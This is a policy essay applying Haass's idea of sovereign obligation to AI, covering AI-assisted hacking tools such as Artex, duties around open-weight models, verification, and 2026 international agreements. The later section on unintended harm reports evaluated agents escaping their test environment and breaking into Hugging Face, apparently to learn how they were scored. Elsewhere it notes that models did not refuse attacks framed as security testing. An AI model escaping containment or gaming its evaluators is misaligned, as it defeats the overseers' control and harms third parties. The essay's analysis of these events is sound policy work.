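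Haass still speaks of obligations. He told Wakin that China had failed to meet its international obligations in global health during the Covid-19 pandemic, which is his idea of sovereign obligation without the term. In the June newsletter he wrote that democracy depends on what citizens owe one another and their country as well as on their rights. None of these texts describes a government's duty to other countries for the AI systems that companies build or run on its territory.

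## Applying the framework to AI in 2026: what fits and what does not

This section applies Haass's framework to AI and does not report his views on AI. The duties it describes are inferences from what he wrote about terrorism, disease and cyberspace.

### Why AI looks like a case for sovereign obligation

AI fits sovereign obligation well because a model built in one country can run and do harm almost anywhere. The China specialist Scott Singer writes in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026) that a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen or hack financial markets threatens everyone, whether it comes from San Francisco or Hangzhou. A government can regulate its own developers strictly and still suffer from models released elsewhere. It therefore has the motive Haass relied on, which is to accept obligations so that other governments will accept them too.

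Several of Haass's duties apply to AI with little change. As with terrorism, a government would refrain from AI-assisted attacks, try to stop people on its soil from launching them, and punish those who did. As with disease, it would warn other governments of a danger it had found, such as a model that tests showed could break into power stations' computer systems.

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 show why governments might want such duties. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, explains that attackers were combining software meant for testing an organisation's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave an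 AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a weakness.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Attackers probably used AI in many of these breaches, but the count covers unauthorised access of every kind. One attack on a cloud provider can also produce reports from many of its customers.

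### An open-weight model and three countries

Suppose a company in one country publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Criminals in a second country then bypass its safeguards and use it to hack firms in a third.

The criminals' government has the clearest duty to find and prosecute them, just as Haass wanted governments to go after hackers who used older tools. AI mainly increases the number of people that government has to watch, because attackers now need less skill.

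The obligations of the publisher's government are harder to determine. The publisher has attacked nobody, and defenders can use its model too. Haass's proposals for cyberspace cover the conduct of governments and hackers but not what toolmakers may publish. The duty he assigns governments to detect, report and contain outbreaks is a better guide. Here, it would require the government to have the model tested, tell others about any dangerous abilities, and keep the model from spreading until the publisher had dealt with them. Almost all of this has to happen before publication, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

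The victims' government also has a duty to warn others quickly, which it can do only if its own firms tell it what happened. Japan requires companies to report leaks of personal information within three to five days of discovering them. The victims' government should also make firms fix known weaknesses, since intruders often use one company's systems to reach another's. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting nothing new and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A publisher's government accused of carelessness could fairly reply that the victims had neglected basic security.

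The evidence needed to prove a breach depends on which government is accused. To blame the criminals' government, investigators must show where the attackers were and that the authorities could have acted but did not. AI makes it harder to locate the attackers. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, so investigators can no longer recognise a group as easily by its tools.

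The case against the publisher's government is easier to investigate in one respect, because anyone can download an open-weight model and test its safeguards. But finding weak safeguards would not show that the attack depended on that model, since the criminals could probably have used another. It would also not show that the government had failed in a duty, because governments have not agreed on what testing publishers must do.

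Penalties also work better in some cases than in others. Other governments can name the criminals' government, impose sanctions on it or retaliate, as Haass proposed for cyberattacks. If they excluded the publisher from their markets, it would lose customers, but the model would stay in circulation. If a government lacked the experts to test models, Haass's approach to disease suggests helping it before punishing it.

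Artex, an open-source hacking tool, is a real case that comes close to this example. It appeared in the summer of 2026 on GitHub, a code-sharing site owned by the American company Microsoft, and it directs whichever language model the user connects to it. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, names its developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. In October Li said that malicious actors had abused the tool, but denied responsibility for their crimes. Li later removed it from GitHub, though copies and a commercial version still circulate.

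Artex attacks did damage in several countries. Attackers used it to take personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). Another campaign broke into a cloud backup service and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers. ABC Color's *Los ciberataques en Japón y Corea del Sur emplearon la misma IA* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of the Japanese technology group GMO also found Artex in attacks in Japan.

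The US security firm CrowdStrike accused Chinese individuals and institutions of using AI tools against South Korean financial firms. According to Sina's *美公司指控中国个人和机构用AI工具攻击韩国金融机构，外交部回应* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning did not know the details, and said that China opposes hacking and acts against it by law. That answer is hard to challenge under the existing UN norm, which covers only what a state knowingly allows. Sovereign obligation would also require China to investigate and say what it found once South Korea had supplied evidence.

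This duty would fall on the United States as well as China. The FBI found that attackers most often ran Artex on Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and apparently did not refuse when users described the work as security testing. But Artex also works with Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, and it spread through an American website. Any rule that held China responsible for DeepSeek's models would also let other countries hold the United States responsible for American models and websites.

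### Whether governments can bind the companies

Sovereign obligation assumes that a government can control what happens on its territory. But in AI, companies hold most of the capability and much of the knowledge a regulator would need. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal compares more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024 with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. He adds that the leading laboratories understand what they are building better than regulators do.

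In *The AI power paradox*, the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman (2023) drew a radical conclusion from this imbalance. They thought AI moved too fast for governments to make useful rules in time, and wanted companies to sign international agreements alongside states. Haass had made a milder version of this point about drug companies and global health.

Yet governments have since shown that they can bind AI companies by law. From January 2027, a New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines will run up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California already requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report incidents within 15 days. The federal government went further in June,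 when an executive order took a frontier model off the world market, according to Görgen (2026) in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*. In China, Segal writes, there is little doubt that the Communist Party commands the technology companies.

These laws are evidence against the claim that states are powerless, but they do not yet amount to sovereign obligation. California and New York do not conduct American foreign policy, and developers send their reports to state officials, not to the governments of other countries that an incident might affect. The revenue threshold also limits coverage to the largest companies, which would leave out an individual engineer who publishes a tool like Artex.

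### Rivals who want the same technology

Governments have little to gain from an epidemic or from carbon dioxide, but a great deal to gain from AI, which gives them a reason to refuse limits that would also protect them. The policy scholar Michaela Dodge and the physicist Michael Hochberg (2026) argue against any agreement on such limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They say China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American law would hold American companies to it, and that China would benefit from slowing everyone else down because it trails in models and computing hardware. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control, and conclude that the United States should move as fast as it can and deny China chips, software and talent.

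There is evidence that a government may show less restraint than it asks of others. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets. Three months earlier, China's premier had proposed a global plan for governing AI.

But Dodge and Hochberg's argument is mainly about treaties that restrict how powerful AI may become. Most duties under sovereign obligation would require governments to give up less. The Chinese government gains little when criminals rob South Korean banks, and prosecuting those criminals would not weaken its army or its AI industry. The argument applies more strongly to publishers of open models. These models have won Chinese companies users around the world and put pressure on American competitors, so a duty to hold back a risky model could deprive China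 of a real advantage.

Singer accepts that the two countries distrust each other and will keep competing, but thinks they can still cooperate. He proposes small agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing ways to verify promises. Officials could compare their general approaches to testing models without revealing the details of how they get the models to behave dangerously. Each agreement would have to benefit both sides by itself, and its success would make a larger one more credible.

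Events soon gave this approach some support. Hendrix (2026) reports in *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* that later in September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue talking about AI and to set up a channel for discussing serious AI security incidents. Dodge and Hochberg could reply, correctly, that a channel requires China to give up nothing. Rivals can agree on one for that reason, so the agreement does not show that they would agree to anything that slowed them down.

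### Checking promises about a fast-moving technology

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, favours talks with China but sees why arms control is a poor model for them. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, notes that counting algorithms, and working out everything one can do, is much harder than counting missiles. A fairly clear line separates nuclear power from nuclear weapons, but the same AI model can advance medical research and help plan an attack. Dodge and Hochberg go further and call verification impossible, since a model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (By their own account, Claude largely wrote the part of their article that contains this argument.)

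Their own policy of denying China advanced chips raises a difficulty for them, because it also requires someone to find out where the chips go. They report that chips were smuggled through Singapore and that Chinese organisations sought restricted chips through cloud services. If officials can track chips well enough to enforce a ban, they could also use that tracking to check some limits on computing power. Stopping a sale is still easier than inspecting a data centre inside a rival's borders, so the comparison is limited.

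Sovereign obligation has an advantage here because many of its duties concern what a government does, which outsiders can often observe. They can see whether it has passed a law on testing, answered a request for help or put a hacker on trial. They can also test open-weight models themselves. But they could not see secret military programmes or unreleased models, so a government would have to rely on a rival's word about those. Haass found the same weakness in climate diplomacy.

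Another problem is that AI can spread faster than governments can negotiate. Sullivan recalls that American and Chinese diplomats needed more than a year to agree that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Artex, by contrast, was in use around the world within a few months of its release, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

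Governments could respond by agreeing on general duties and leaving the details to officials who meet often. A duty to test powerful models and warn of serious incidents would still apply as new models came out, which would avoid the obsolescence Singer worries about. But general duties are vague, so a government could claim to have taken reasonable care when nobody had agreed on what that involved. Singer also notes that neither the United States nor China has tools to determine with confidence whether a model is safe.

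### Harm that nobody intended

In Haass's cyberspace cases, somebody intends harm, but AI agents can now break into computers when neither their developer nor any government wanted them to. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys.

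The most serious known case involved OpenAI agents that left their test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim appeared to be learning how the evaluators were scoring them.

Sovereign obligation is broader than a rule against attacking other countries, which would not cover an escaped AI agent. A government has a duty to deal with an epidemic even though nobody intends one. With an escaped agent, whether a government had met its duty would depend on whether it had required sensible precautions and warned others in time. Domestic law already works this way, and California did not need to allege that OpenAI wanted the attack when it sued the company in November. The state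 alleged that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

The victim's government may still not know whether it is facing an accident or an attack, and may retaliate before it finds out. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could help, as could the regular contacts Haass recommended at the Caixin Summit.

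The other difficulty is that Haass assigns responsibility by territory, while an agent might run on a model from one country, take instructions from a user in another and copy itself to servers in ten more. Each of those governments would have some duty to stop it, but it would be unclear which one had failed. Hendrix points to a proposal by Howard Fei, a graduate student at Johns Hopkins University, for Trump and Xi to agree on limits for AI-enabled worms, programs that spread by themselves and adapt as they go. A ban on releasing them would at least let governments act before they had to decide which country was responsible for a worm.

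### What governments agreed to in 2026

To put sovereign obligation into practice, governments would have to accept duties towards one another, apply them to companies and individuals at home, and face some consequence for failing. The initiatives of 2026 include some of these elements.

In July, China and 28 other countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Görgen, a Brazilian policy specialist, describes it as multilateral, with a Global South outlook. It therefore partly answers an objection to Haass, whose list of governments to consult included none from Africa or Latin America. Dodge and Hochberg see it as an attempt to build a rival to Western institutions, with Beijing setting the rules. Either way, governments can use the organisation to agree on duties, but its existence does not create those duties. China has also said that it wants binding matters settled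 more widely. Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) quotes Mao calling for new rules on AI and cybersecurity under the UN, at the same briefing where she dismissed British warnings about Chinese hacking.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, is closer to Haass in substance. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents, much as his disease rule requires, and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". But it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). Six countries signed, including France and Canada, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Companies are now parties to an international agreement,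 as Bremmer and Suleyman wanted, but the American ones have made promises that their own government has not. If OpenAI failed to warn a foreign government of an incident, that government could complain to the company but could not hold the United States to the agreement.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Independent oversight would provide the checking that the Paris Call lacks. However, Haass expected such agreements to take years or decades, and he thought it premature to begin with the UN.

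The United States is the main obstacle to a universal agreement. At the General Assembly in September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme of control" for AI. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...*. His administration has nevertheless restricted a frontier model by executive order and planned government reviews of others before release. It seems willing to control AI companies for American purposes, but it does not accept any obligation to others to do so.

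The September agreement between Trump and Xi is the only arrangement that includes the two governments with the most control over frontier AI. It also resembles the private, bilateral consultation Haass wanted to begin with. It commits the two governments to discuss serious incidents, but not to prevent them, compensate victims or punish anyone responsible. It does not include South Korea or Japan, whose companies were among the first known victims of Artex.
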